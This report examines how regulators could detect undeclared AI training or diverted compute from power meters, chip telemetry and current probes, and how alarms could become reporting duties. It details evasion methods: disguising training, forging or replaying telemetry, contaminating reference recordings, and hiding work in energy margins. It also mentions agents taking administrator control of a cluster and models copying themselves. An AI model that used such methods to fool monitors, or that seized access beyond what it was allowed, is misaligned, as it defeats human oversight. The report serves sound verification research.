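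*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes smoothing the load with a large battery at the edge of the site. A verifier can still see the fluctuations by putting a meter on the inner side of the battery. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery's own connection would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

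Choukse and colleagues prefer to put energy storage in the racks, partly because it protects more of the site's equipment from the swings. This is much less convenient for a verifier, whose meters would have to go inside the racks too. The description of Meta's site gives an idea of how many meters each position would need:

| Position of the meters | Approximate number at Meta's site | Smoothing that could still hide the rhythm |
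|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One or a few | Any kind |
| Main switchboards | 60 | Rack batteries, chip settings, software |
| Power panels feeding the racks | 700 or more | Rack batteries, chip settings, software |
| Inside the racks, after any battery | 2,300 | Chip settings, software |

The verifier might not need to meter all 2,300 racks. A large synchronous run makes power draw rise and fall in the same pattern on every rack it uses, so if the run occupies 90% of the racks, the chance that it uses none of three racks picked at random is one in a thousand. The operator mustn't know in advance which racks the verifier will pick, so inspectors would have to be able to move the meters or choose among many sealed ones.

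Chips can smooth their own power draw by running dummy calculations. An ordinary power meter then records a flat line wherever it is placed, and the verifier needs a much faster probe close to the chip. A simpler precaution would be to make operators declare any smoothing they use, along with its settings. An operator that claims to run only inference but smooths away a one-second rhythm in its power draw would then need to explain why.

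## What does the activity of a single chip reveal?

Measurements of a single chip can usually show whether it is training a model, running a finished one, or doing something unrelated to AI. In one small experiment they also showed whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. Disguised training is harder to recognise, and one detector caught only 43% of it under the hardest disguise in these studies.

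Chip-level readings can reveal events too small to notice in a building's total, such as eight chips mining cryptocurrency among 10,000. The verifier's main difficulty is getting readings it can trust.

### Telemetry and current probes

NVIDIA's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar figures to the computer they sit in. Collecting this telemetry adds almost no overhead, and operators already do it to find faults and idle hardware. NVIDIA also offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small program on each machine to send the readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The operator can then see which chips have crossed a limit for power or temperature. A regulator would therefore not need to invent a way to gather telemetry, though the service is voluntary and is meant for maintenance, not for finding undeclared work.

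*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that NVIDIA's power readings can be off by about 5% in either direction. On an H100 drawing 700 watts, that is 35 watts, whereas NVIDIA had claimed an error of 5 watts. By default, the H100 also averages each reading over a full second, which would hide the once-a-second rhythm that a site meter is meant to detect. Another setting shortens the averaging period to 25 milliseconds.

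A bigger problem is that telemetry passes through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could report made-up figures, or replay telemetry from a permitted job while the chip did something else. A better detector wouldn't help, because its input would be false.

On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence checks digitally signed evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware (its built-in software). This check covers the chip's configuration but does not cover the power and temperature readings, which still go through a program on the operator's machine.

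*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists what else telemetry would need to work against a dishonest operator. The verifier's software would have to read the figures from a source the operator can't alter. The hardware would have to sign them so nobody could substitute or replay old ones. The verifier would also need proof that the operator hadn't replaced the monitoring program with a more lenient one.

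O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reported on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open challenge. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security features. Manufacturers usually can't fix such flaws in chips they have already made.

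How much forgery matters depends on who might do it. A cloud company that monitors a customer can mostly trust its own telemetry, because the customer controls only its own programs. But a developer that owns its data centre controls everything in it, including the telemetry. An AI agent could also forge readings. In July 2026 agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters. Nothing suggests that they touched its monitoring, but an agent with that much control could presumably send false readings to both the operator and the regulator.

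In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that might still be useful when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the machine around it. Their method measures timing and memory delays, which change when other work competes for the chip. It would probably be better at showing that a chip is busy than what it is doing. They present the method as a complement to other mechanisms.

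A current probe does not rely on the operator's software. Two of the studies below used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a chip's power cables and picks up the current's magnetic field. An operator who doesn't tamper with the probe can change the reading only by changing what the chip does. But the verifier has to install and guard the probe, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect to require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cases, with inspectors examining a random sample. Operators would want to inspect the probes too, in case one hid a spying device.

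### Recognising training from telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari took nine standard readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. More detailed software counters exist, but collecting them made jobs take at least 13 times as long in one system that Rahman and Tajdari cite.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The runs included ordinary training and inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 runs, training was disguised as something else.

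The detector is a random forest, which classifies each stretch of data by a vote among many decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second windows from runs not used to build it. On types of chip missing from its training data, it was at least 99% accurate for undisguised work. A regulator could therefore build one detector and use it at many sites.

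The detector misclassified 3.06% of the 30-second windows without training as training. If a regulator treated each of those as an alarm, a chip that did no training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would reduce that number, but perhaps not by much, because the errors probably cluster in particular jobs.

Training is recognisable partly because it needs more computing than inference. Both run a forward pass on each piece of text, but training also runs a backward pass to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari rightly argue that an operator can spread out the extra energy this uses or train less, but can't eliminate it. However, a chip running a lot of inference can work just as hard as one that is training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 setups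 that weren't training did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. The detector therefore also needs to look at how the readings change over time.

For the disguised runs, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector to recognise them. They then tested the detector on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of the training data. On average it caught 92%.

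The disguises that were hardest to detect came in the last round, when the evader could study the detector's previous version. Some fooled that version up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other such disguises, the detector caught between 43% and 87% of the ones it had not seen. It caught all of them once its training data included examples of them. A regulator would therefore have to keep its detector secret and update it often, and an operator with a new disguise might still evade detection for a while.

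The detector did better when several chips trained one model together, catching at least 99.6% of those disguised runs on machines with up to eight chips. These multi-chip cases matter more for frontier training because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip.

### The dip at the end of a training step

Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on one H200 and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings covered 17 openly available models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI jobs. On models left out of its training data, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

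Training differs from inference mainly in the last part of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters, which inference never does. The update involves a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic, so the current drops deeply but briefly. This drop appears even when a single chip trains alone, because it doesn't depend on the pauses in which chips wait for one another. Those pauses produce the rhythm on a building's power meter.

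The probe took about 10 million readings a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 a second, the detector's accuracy fell only to 95%, so a verifier could probably use much simpler equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They trained a detector on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each disguise in turn. The detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the other. Adding a rule that specifically detects the dip raised that figure to at least 98%. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise had got past the detector, so the improved result doesn't show how well the system would handle another unexpected disguise.

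The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a disguised run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete parameter update. In very large jobs, a training step may last tens of seconds, so a five-second recording could easily miss the update and a verifier would have to record for longer.

### Learning only the declared work

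Both of these detectors learn from examples of training, so a disguise that nobody foresaw can get past them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used a monitor that learns only the declared work and flags anything that doesn't resemble it.

The experiment used a probe on one H200, 23.4 hours of recordings, and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. Reading and generating produce different probe signals because arithmetic limits how fast the chip reads prompts, while memory traffic limits how fast it generates answers.

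The verifier first records the declared work. A program cuts the recordings into five-second windows and calculates 25 figures for each, such as measures of how the signal divides among frequencies.

The program then fits a "one-class" model, which learns what normal windows look like without examples of abnormal ones. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random values of the 25 figures until each window is alone or nearly so. An unusual window ends up alone after few splits, just as random cuts through a list of people's heights would soon separate a man of 2.20 metres from everyone else. Windows that need fewer splits get higher scores.

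The verifier then needs a threshold, which Kimpson set using recordings of declared work from another day. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 5% of the 340 windows in those recordings exceeded.

The monitor can then run continuously, with a new window starting every second. The alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and stops after five normal windows in a row.

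On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes inside work declared as inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably triggered by the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. The result also held under stricter and looser alarm rules.

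The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes, when the chip was generating answers, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate for that activity could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading, so the false alarm rate for that is unknown.

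The scores for declared and undeclared work were also close. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and windows of training or non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because of the first window of each run of answer generation, which the three-out-of-five rule would filter out.

The check also requires the declared work to look the same from day to day. In a rougher version, Kimpson used a four-minute sample from a single session as the reference, and the check flagged 29% of the windows in which the chip did the same job on other days. A verifier would need recordings from several days, as in the main experiment.

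### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on the reference, which consists of the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways and found that some mistakes are obvious and others are invisible.

If the inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle, the monitor treats idling as abnormal. In the experiment, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, meaning that the monitor is useless but the failure is obvious.

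Inspectors could leave idling out of the recordings used to fit the model but include it in those used to set the threshold. Idle windows would then differ from the data the model was fitted to, so they would score high and raise the threshold. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, which is higher than the training windows scored. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. From outside, these results looked the same as those of a perfect monitor watching an honest operator. Kimpson calls this a silent failure, and a small clerical mistake can cause it without any cheating.

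An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by secretly training while the inspectors make their recordings. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows used to set the threshold reduced detection of the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero. The threshold lies at the top 5% of scores, and 5% of 358 windows is about 18, so the training windows filled the top 5% and raised the threshold into the range of their own scores.

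If the other part of the reference contains training, the model learns to classify training as normal. When this contamination made up 7% of that part, about four minutes, the monitor completely stopped flagging a separate run of ordinary training. It kept flagging other kinds of training until the contamination was much greater.

A verifier therefore has to run known training on the chip from time to time and check that an alarm starts, since an absence of alarms isn't evidence that the monitor works. The working monitor flagged 100% of such test windows, while the one with the raised idle threshold flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed it.

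But an easy test can give false reassurance. After the minute and a half of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, even though it missed the hardest hidden run completely. The test cases therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as a real disguise would. The verifier can build the monitor without disguised training but still needs it for testing, which removes some of the method's appeal.

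The verifier must also make sure that the operator isn't training during the reference recordings. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead. Baker and colleagues suggest making the reference recordings on the verifier's own chips, which the operator couldn't access. The patterns would then have to carry over from one chip to another, and Kimpson tested only one chip.

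### Which question suits incident reporting?

The two kinds of detector answer different questions. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's answers "is this training?", while Kimpson's check answers "is this what the operator declared?". They should respond differently to the events that a regulator might care about:

| What the chip is doing | Training classifier | Declaration check |
|---|---|---|
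| Undeclared training at a site that declared only inference | Alarm | Alarm |
| Declared training | Alarm, though nothing is wrong | No alarm, if the reference includes it |
| Mining cryptocurrency | No alarm | Alarm |
| A permitted job that nobody declared | No alarm, unless it is training | Alarm, if it looks different enough |
| Declared inference for an agent that is breaking into a website | No alarm | No alarm |

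The declaration check suits a compute trigger better because the duty is to explain departures from the declaration, which the check detects. It would also cover diverted capacity like Alibaba's. In Kimpson's experiment, nearly an hour of undeclared non-AI work kept the check in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a training classifier raised no alarm. Such a classifier usually separates AI from non-AI work before it looks for training, so a regulator could also ask for the result of that first step, but only if someone had thought of this in advance.

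As with a site meter, an alarm doesn't prove a breach. Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so it trained no model. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which start an investigation.

The declaration check has a serious weakness at sites that are permitted to train. Their reference would have to include training, and the contamination experiment suggests that the monitor would then accept undeclared training of the same kind. A classifier wouldn't help much, because permitted runs would also trigger its alarm. The check is therefore best suited to sites that declare only inference. A developer's main training cluster would need another method, such as an audit of its job records.

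A cloud company with thousands of customers would also struggle to declare and record every job in advance. A classifier might be more practical there, because the company could look for large training runs without knowing what each customer normally does.

Neither approach is clearly better at simply detecting training. A classifier that Kimpson fitted to recordings from the same chip, including examples of training, also found all 188 episodes. Using data from elsewhere gave worse results. Of two detectors rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, one missed the hardest hidden run entirely, and the other caught it but also classed all prompt reading as training. Kimpson's equipment differed from theirs, which may explain some of these errors, but a regulator would face the same kind of difference between its laboratory and a real site.

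A regulator could use the declaration check to trigger the duty to explain, and a classifier to decide which alarms to look into first. If the classifier labels the activity as training but the operator blames a faulty controller, an inspector should probably visit soon. The regulator shouldn't close a case just because the classifier finds no training, since it can perform badly when an operator disguises training in a new way.

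### From one card to a cluster

All the probe results come from H200 cards running one job, or one job with another hidden inside it. Kimpson's operator served one small model. A real operator might serve dozens, change them every few weeks, and run several on the same chip. Nobody has measured how much recording that would take or how many false alarms it would cause. Rahman and Tajdari tested far more kinds of work, but they acknowledge leaving out inference for many users at once, which is what most commercial inference chips do.

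It is also unclear whether the declaration check can tell one model's inference from another's. If a stolen model, or one that had copied itself, ran on chips declared for a similar model, the current might look much the same. Kimpson didn't test this case, although a compute trigger is supposed to catch such events.

Kimpson fixed the disguises in advance, and no evader adjusted them to beat the monitor. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual pattern, and use the time saved for something else.

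Some of the equipment would need to change too. Kimpson's recorder had no filter for high-frequency noise, which may have made up most of the signal while the chip was idle. The idle readings helped set the threshold, so a better recorder could raise or lower it. The H200 in these experiments was a plug-in card with its own power cable, which is easy to clamp a probe around. Chips in large training clusters usually sit on a shared board, and Baker and colleagues say that measuring each one precisely may require a redesigned server with a measuring component between each chip and its power supply.

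A verifier could detect a large run by probing a small fraction of a site's chips. If undeclared training used a tenth of a site's 10,000 chips, probes on 44 randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance of covering at least one chip used in the training. But the same number of probes would have only about a 3.5% chance of finding cryptocurrency mining on eight chips. Telemetry covers all 10,000 chips, so it is much better at detecting small diversions, provided the operator is honest.

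The verifier could also check the two sources against each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop chip's telemetry with a cheap power meter at the wall socket and found that, on ordinary work, each extra watt in the telemetry matched about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, but only the meter recorded this. In a data centre, the verifier could compare the telemetry from each probed chip with the probe's recording. If an operator forged telemetry for 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and couldn't tell which of the sealed cases held a working probe, 44 probes would have a 99% chance of catching it.

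## How much undeclared work could a power meter miss?

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate that a power meter on an Nvidia A100 chip could, in the worst case, miss undeclared work equal to 116% of what the chip could do by running its declared kind of work non-stop. The figure falls to about 6% if the verifier can re-run the declared work and several other restrictions apply. But the verifier would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and the researchers say no method of checking it is ready for use.

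The rhythm of a site's power draw can show that a model is being trained without showing how many operations the run used. Heim and colleagues call identifying the kind of work "workload classification" and estimating the amount "compute accounting". Laws with thresholds in operations depend on the amount. An estimate of the amount is useful even if nobody knows what the work was, because a customer who used 10^24 operations in total cannot have trained a model that took 10^25.

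### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

The energy a chip uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus an overhead for things like idling and cooling. The energy per operation varies a lot, and the operator controls most of what makes it vary. A regulator therefore can't calculate the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a fixed energy per operation.

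Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an A100 used per operation when multiplying large tables of numbers. The most efficient version used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the least efficient used 19.5. At those rates, one megawatt-hour is enough for between 1.8 × 10^20 and 4.6 × 10^21 operations.

The number format had the biggest effect on energy per operation, typically changing it by a factor of 13.5 on its own. Calculating with 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than calculating with 8-bit ones.

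The data mattered too, because transistors use energy when they switch. Multiplying zeros switches very few of them, while numbers in which every bit is the opposite of the one before switch far more. The choice of data changed energy use by a factor of about 1.9. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training software, cites an earlier test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying tables of random numbers than tables of fixed numbers of the same size.

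A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. The computing centre did not let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock, so they used a rough estimate from physics, a factor of 1.5. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang varied the clock speed of H100 chips in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). Lower speeds cut the energy per unit of training by up to 28% and slowed the work by only 0.4%. Much of that saving came from chips that were waiting for others. When the same chips alternated between generating text and training, the savings were 5% to 12%.

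A better meter would not solve the problem, because different amounts of work can use the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter, and the uncertainty remains. Monitoring for longer helps to detect a training rhythm but doesn't help much here, because the amount of work an operator can hide grows with each hour.

A regulator with only a power meter has to infer the work from the energy used, which is much harder than predicting energy use from known work. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of an Nvidia B200 chip to within 0.7% on average when they knew how many calculations and data transfers it had performed. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave errors of 6% on average and 25% at worst. None of these tests involved attempts at deception.

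### Calculating the limit

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter readings, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity means the work the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format.

A cheating operator faces two limits. The hidden work must use no more energy than an honest run of the declared work might have used, and it must fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller limit applies:

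β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

- **h** is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- **s** is the uncertainty in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the cost of a hidden one. More declared work gives more cover, so s is multiplied by h.
- **b** is the hidden work that the operator could pay for by reducing overhead.
- **γ** is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared format.

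For the A100, they assume that the operator declares 16-bit work and the verifier has confirmed the format. Each declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so s is (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14.

The 0.51 figure comes from adding increasing numbers of 8-bit multiplications to a fixed ten-second job and measuring the rise in total energy. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given too high a figure, because it would have included power the chip uses anyway.

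Overhead ranged from about 60 watts for a cold chip to 101 watts just after heavy work, including an allowance for measurement error. The 41-watt difference would be enough to power 81 trillion hidden operations per second. That is 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion, so b is 0.26. The chip can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so γ is 2.

The energy limit rises as the declared work increases, while the time limit falls. They meet when the declared work fills 42% of the machine:

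- energy limit: 2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 = 1.16
- time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

Here is what that means for one second on one chip:

| Use of energy | Honest run | Cheating run |
|---|---|---|
| 131 trillion declared operations | 287 joules | 144 joules |
| Overhead | 101 joules | 60 joules |
| 361 trillion hidden operations | None | 184 joules |
| Total | 388 joules | 388 joules |

The cheating operator runs the declared work on data that takes little power to process, keeps overhead low, and uses the saved power for hidden work. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses a faster format. At full speed, the declared work takes 0.42 seconds of each second, and in the remaining 0.58 seconds the chip can do more 8-bit operations than it could do 16-bit operations in a full second.

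A declared load of 42% wouldn't look odd, because that is normal for a training run. A fully loaded chip would have no room for hidden work. If a chip were declared idle, a power meter could miss undeclared work using 26% of its capacity.

### Could an operator really hide that much?

The 1.16 figure assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at once, which may not be achievable. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built some cheating runs to see how much work they could hide in practice.

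Each honest run did a fixed amount of 16-bit work on data that takes more energy to process, then idled until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run did the same declared work on data that takes less energy to process and filled some of the remaining time with 8-bit work. It passed if its energy use was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, a cheating run passed with another 41% hidden, so the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work. The formula gives a limit of 72% at that load.

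The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure uses Nvidia's published speeds. It would be 0.91 at the lower speeds the chip reached in these tests.

Neither figure describes useful hidden work, though. The 0.51 picojoules is the energy per operation for multiplying zeros, and the hidden work in the cheating runs used almost as little. In a more realistic test, part of a small language model processing real text in 8-bit format used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Using that value lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40, even if the verifier re-runs nothing. The test did not include training, which might use more or less energy per operation.

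The limit is also lower, at 0.66, if the hidden work has to use the same 16-bit format as the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for secret frontier training, because they don't consider training in 8-bit integers practical. That may be true of the A100, which dates from 2020, but a regulator can no longer assume that serious training needs 16-bit numbers. Newer chips support other low-precision formats, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of an 8-bit version.

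Newer chips could also make hidden work faster. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 1,926 trillion operations per second for a B200 in 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit, which would make γ about 4. If nothing else changed, the A100's worst case of 1.16 would rise to about 1.56. But the other values would change too, and nobody has measured them all on a B200.

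### What each extra check contributes

The largest source of uncertainty is how much energy the declared work uses. The verifier can reduce this uncertainty by re-running the work on its own chips with the same data and measuring the energy. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules then narrows, leaving only the uncertainty from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which lowers β to 0.34. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, so the assumption is reasonable for identical chips. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54. Chips in a large fleet may vary more than these four did. *PRISM* (2025) found that the time taken for the same calculation varied by 1.6% to 14% across more than 20,000 Nvidia chips,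 although it compared time and not energy.

Re-running the declared work achieves little unless the verifier also knows the clock speed. An operator could run the work at a slow, efficient speed and let the verifier measure it at a faster one. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays at about 1. The chip could report its own clock speed in a form the operator can't forge, the site could lock all its clocks, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. Kimpson and colleagues consider these methods not yet ready.

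They then assume that hidden work takes at least as much energy as the language-model test, which lowers β to 0.071. If the chip is busy throughout, its overhead must also be higher than a cold chip's, and β falls to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. Measuring it directly with a trusted sensor would reduce β to 0.030.

The table applies these fractions to a site that can perform 10^19 operations per second, about what 10,000 H100s can do.

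| What the verifier knows or assumes, each added to those above | β | Time needed to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 10 days |
| Energy cost from re-running it, at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 34 days |
| Hidden work costs as much as the language-model test | 0.071 | 5 months |
| The chip is never cold | 0.059 | 6 months |
| Overhead measured directly | 0.030 | 13 months |

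These times are only rough illustrations. All the measurements come from energy counters built into A100 chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site, where an operator could spread declared work unevenly between chips and a meter would also record the cooling equipment. The times are also shorter at larger sites. With 100,000 H100s and a β of 0.059, hiding 10^25 operations would take about 20 days.

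### What this means for a reporting rule

A regulator could not enforce a rule such as "report any run of more than 10^25 operations" from an energy total alone. At the site in the table, an operator might fit an undeclared run of that size into ten days without using more energy than its declared work could explain.

An energy total can still rule out large runs at small sites. At 0.51 picojoules each, 10^25 operations need about 1,400 megawatt-hours. If a site's A100s used less than that in a year, they cannot have done 10^25 operations that year, whatever the operator declared. The threshold would have to be lower for newer chips.

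Rules also have to specify which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If a regulator compared a hardware estimate with a declaration that left out the repeats, an honest operator could seem to have hidden work equal to half the declared run.

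For sites that declare their work, it may be better to set the trigger in energy. The verifier could re-run samples of the declared jobs, calculate how much energy they should have needed, and ask the operator to explain any excess above a set margin. This avoids the unreliable step of converting energy into operations. But the verifier could not tell from the excess how much hidden work took place, because the same energy can power five times as many operations on zeros as in the language-model test.

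The margin determines how often honest operators have to explain themselves. In the calculation above, the verifier raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that an honest run would use, so honest operators should rarely trigger it. A smaller margin would catch more hidden work, but it would also flag honest operators whose data took more power to process or whose building was hot.

Baker and colleagues point out a similar problem with comparing the chip-hours a site used with the chip-hours its declared work should have taken. Suppose the regulator assumes that a job ran at 50% of peak speed, but it ran at 30%. The declared work would explain only 6,000 of every 10,000 chip-hours, and an honest operator would have to account for the other 4,000. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their software, perhaps with compensation.

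All these comparisons assume that the declared work took place. An operator that declares a job it never ran can use that job's whole energy allowance for something else. Baker and colleagues also describe less obvious tricks, such as claiming to have run the same job several times, or submitting a program padded with calculations that the operator skips. A verifier could check for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but the researchers expect padded programs to be harder to catch.

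If a law has to depend on the number of operations, the regulator may need to count them inside the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a system in which secured hardware keeps a running count across many chips. Operators would have to explain data brought in from outside, or accept a delay before using it, so that they could not pass off the results of an earlier run as fresh data. This would measure operations far more directly than a power meter does, but only if the operator couldn't tamper with the hardware.

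## How would a reading become a duty to report?

A law could start a reporting deadline when an alarm goes off, even if no one has decided that something has gone wrong. American nuclear plants already follow a similar rule and must call their regulator when certain safety systems switch on. The sequence of steps and the five triggers below combine ideas from nuclear safety, finance and research on compute verification.

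### When a nuclear plant has to call

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives a plant four hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after anything sets off the system that shuts down a running reactor. The plant has eight hours if certain other systems start, such as emergency cooling pumps or backup diesel generators. Staff don't have to judge whether the event was dangerous. The NRC wants these calls quickly because it may have to act at once to protect the public or need accurate information when the public is worried.

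Several details would suit AI hardware. A plant doesn't have to report a safety system that starts as part of a planned test. It does have to report an event that should have set off emergency cooling, even if the cooling didn't start. It has eight hours to report a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, such as the failure of many control-room instruments. During an event, it must also immediately report any plant behaviour that the staff don't understand.

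Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, the plant then has 60 days to send a longer written report on the cause, how staff discovered it, and what they will do to prevent a repeat. If a safety system started because of a false signal, a phone call is usually enough.

This rule relies on the plant's own instruments and its staff's judgment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world, has to allow for governments that might cheat. It uses the word "anomaly" for an unusual observable condition that might result from someone diverting material, or that prevents inspectors from reaching a conclusion. An anomaly starts an inquiry but doesn't prove diversion. Refusal of access can count as an anomaly, as can evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment. If inspectors find an innocent cause for a mismatch in the records,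 the inquiry can end, but otherwise the agency may conclude that material is missing.

### From declaration to incident report

A compute trigger could combine the fixed deadlines set for nuclear plants with the IAEA's independent checks. The inspection times in the table are the IAEA's minimum notice periods for one kind of access, and the 60 days come from the nuclear rule. The other times are only suggestions.

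| Step | Who acts | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Operator | Before work starts, with daily updates | Chips on site, kinds of work, job register, planned tests |
| Measurement | Verifier | Continuously | Meters and probes that the verifier controls, with telemetry as a supplement |
| Alarm | Verifier's software | Minutes to a day after the change | A lasting departure from the declaration |
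| Automatic notice | Verifier's software | Within an hour of the alarm | Time, place and type of departure |
| Explanation | Operator | First reply in 24 hours, written account in three days | Job records, security logs, repair records |
| Inspection | Verifier | 24 hours' notice, or two hours during a visit already under way | Chip counts, original logs, re-runs of sample jobs |
| Incident report | Operator | The existing legal deadline, then a full account within 60 days | Cause, harm and corrective action |

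The operator has to file its declaration before it knows which days the verifier will check. If it could edit the job register after an alarm, it could always add a job that fitted the reading. The IAEA has a system for this, in which a plant sends operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. A fuel factory might report its deliveries and shipments every day. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare what they find with the reports already filed.

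The notice should go to the regulator and the operator at the same time, so that nobody at the company can hold it back. It should also require the operator to keep all its records from the period. But a cheating operator would learn from the notice that it had failed to hide its activity, and after a few notices it might work out what the detector misses. The regulator could make this harder by sometimes inspecting before it sends a notice, and by visiting some sites that have never set off an alarm.

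If the operator explains the reading and its records support the explanation, the regulator can usually close the case. An operator that doesn't know what caused the reading should have to tell the regulator at once, as nuclear plant operators must, and an inspector should visit soon. The regulator should also check a random sample of the explanations it accepts, because otherwise operators would probably settle on a standard one, such as a faulty power controller.

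Others, such as a cloud customer or an electricity supplier, could also file reports or add information to existing ones. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7%.

An incident report is due only if the explanation or the inspection shows that an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation. Most alarms should not lead to a report. But the notice would still matter under laws whose deadlines start when a company has reason to believe that an incident occurred, because the company could no longer claim that it had no warning.

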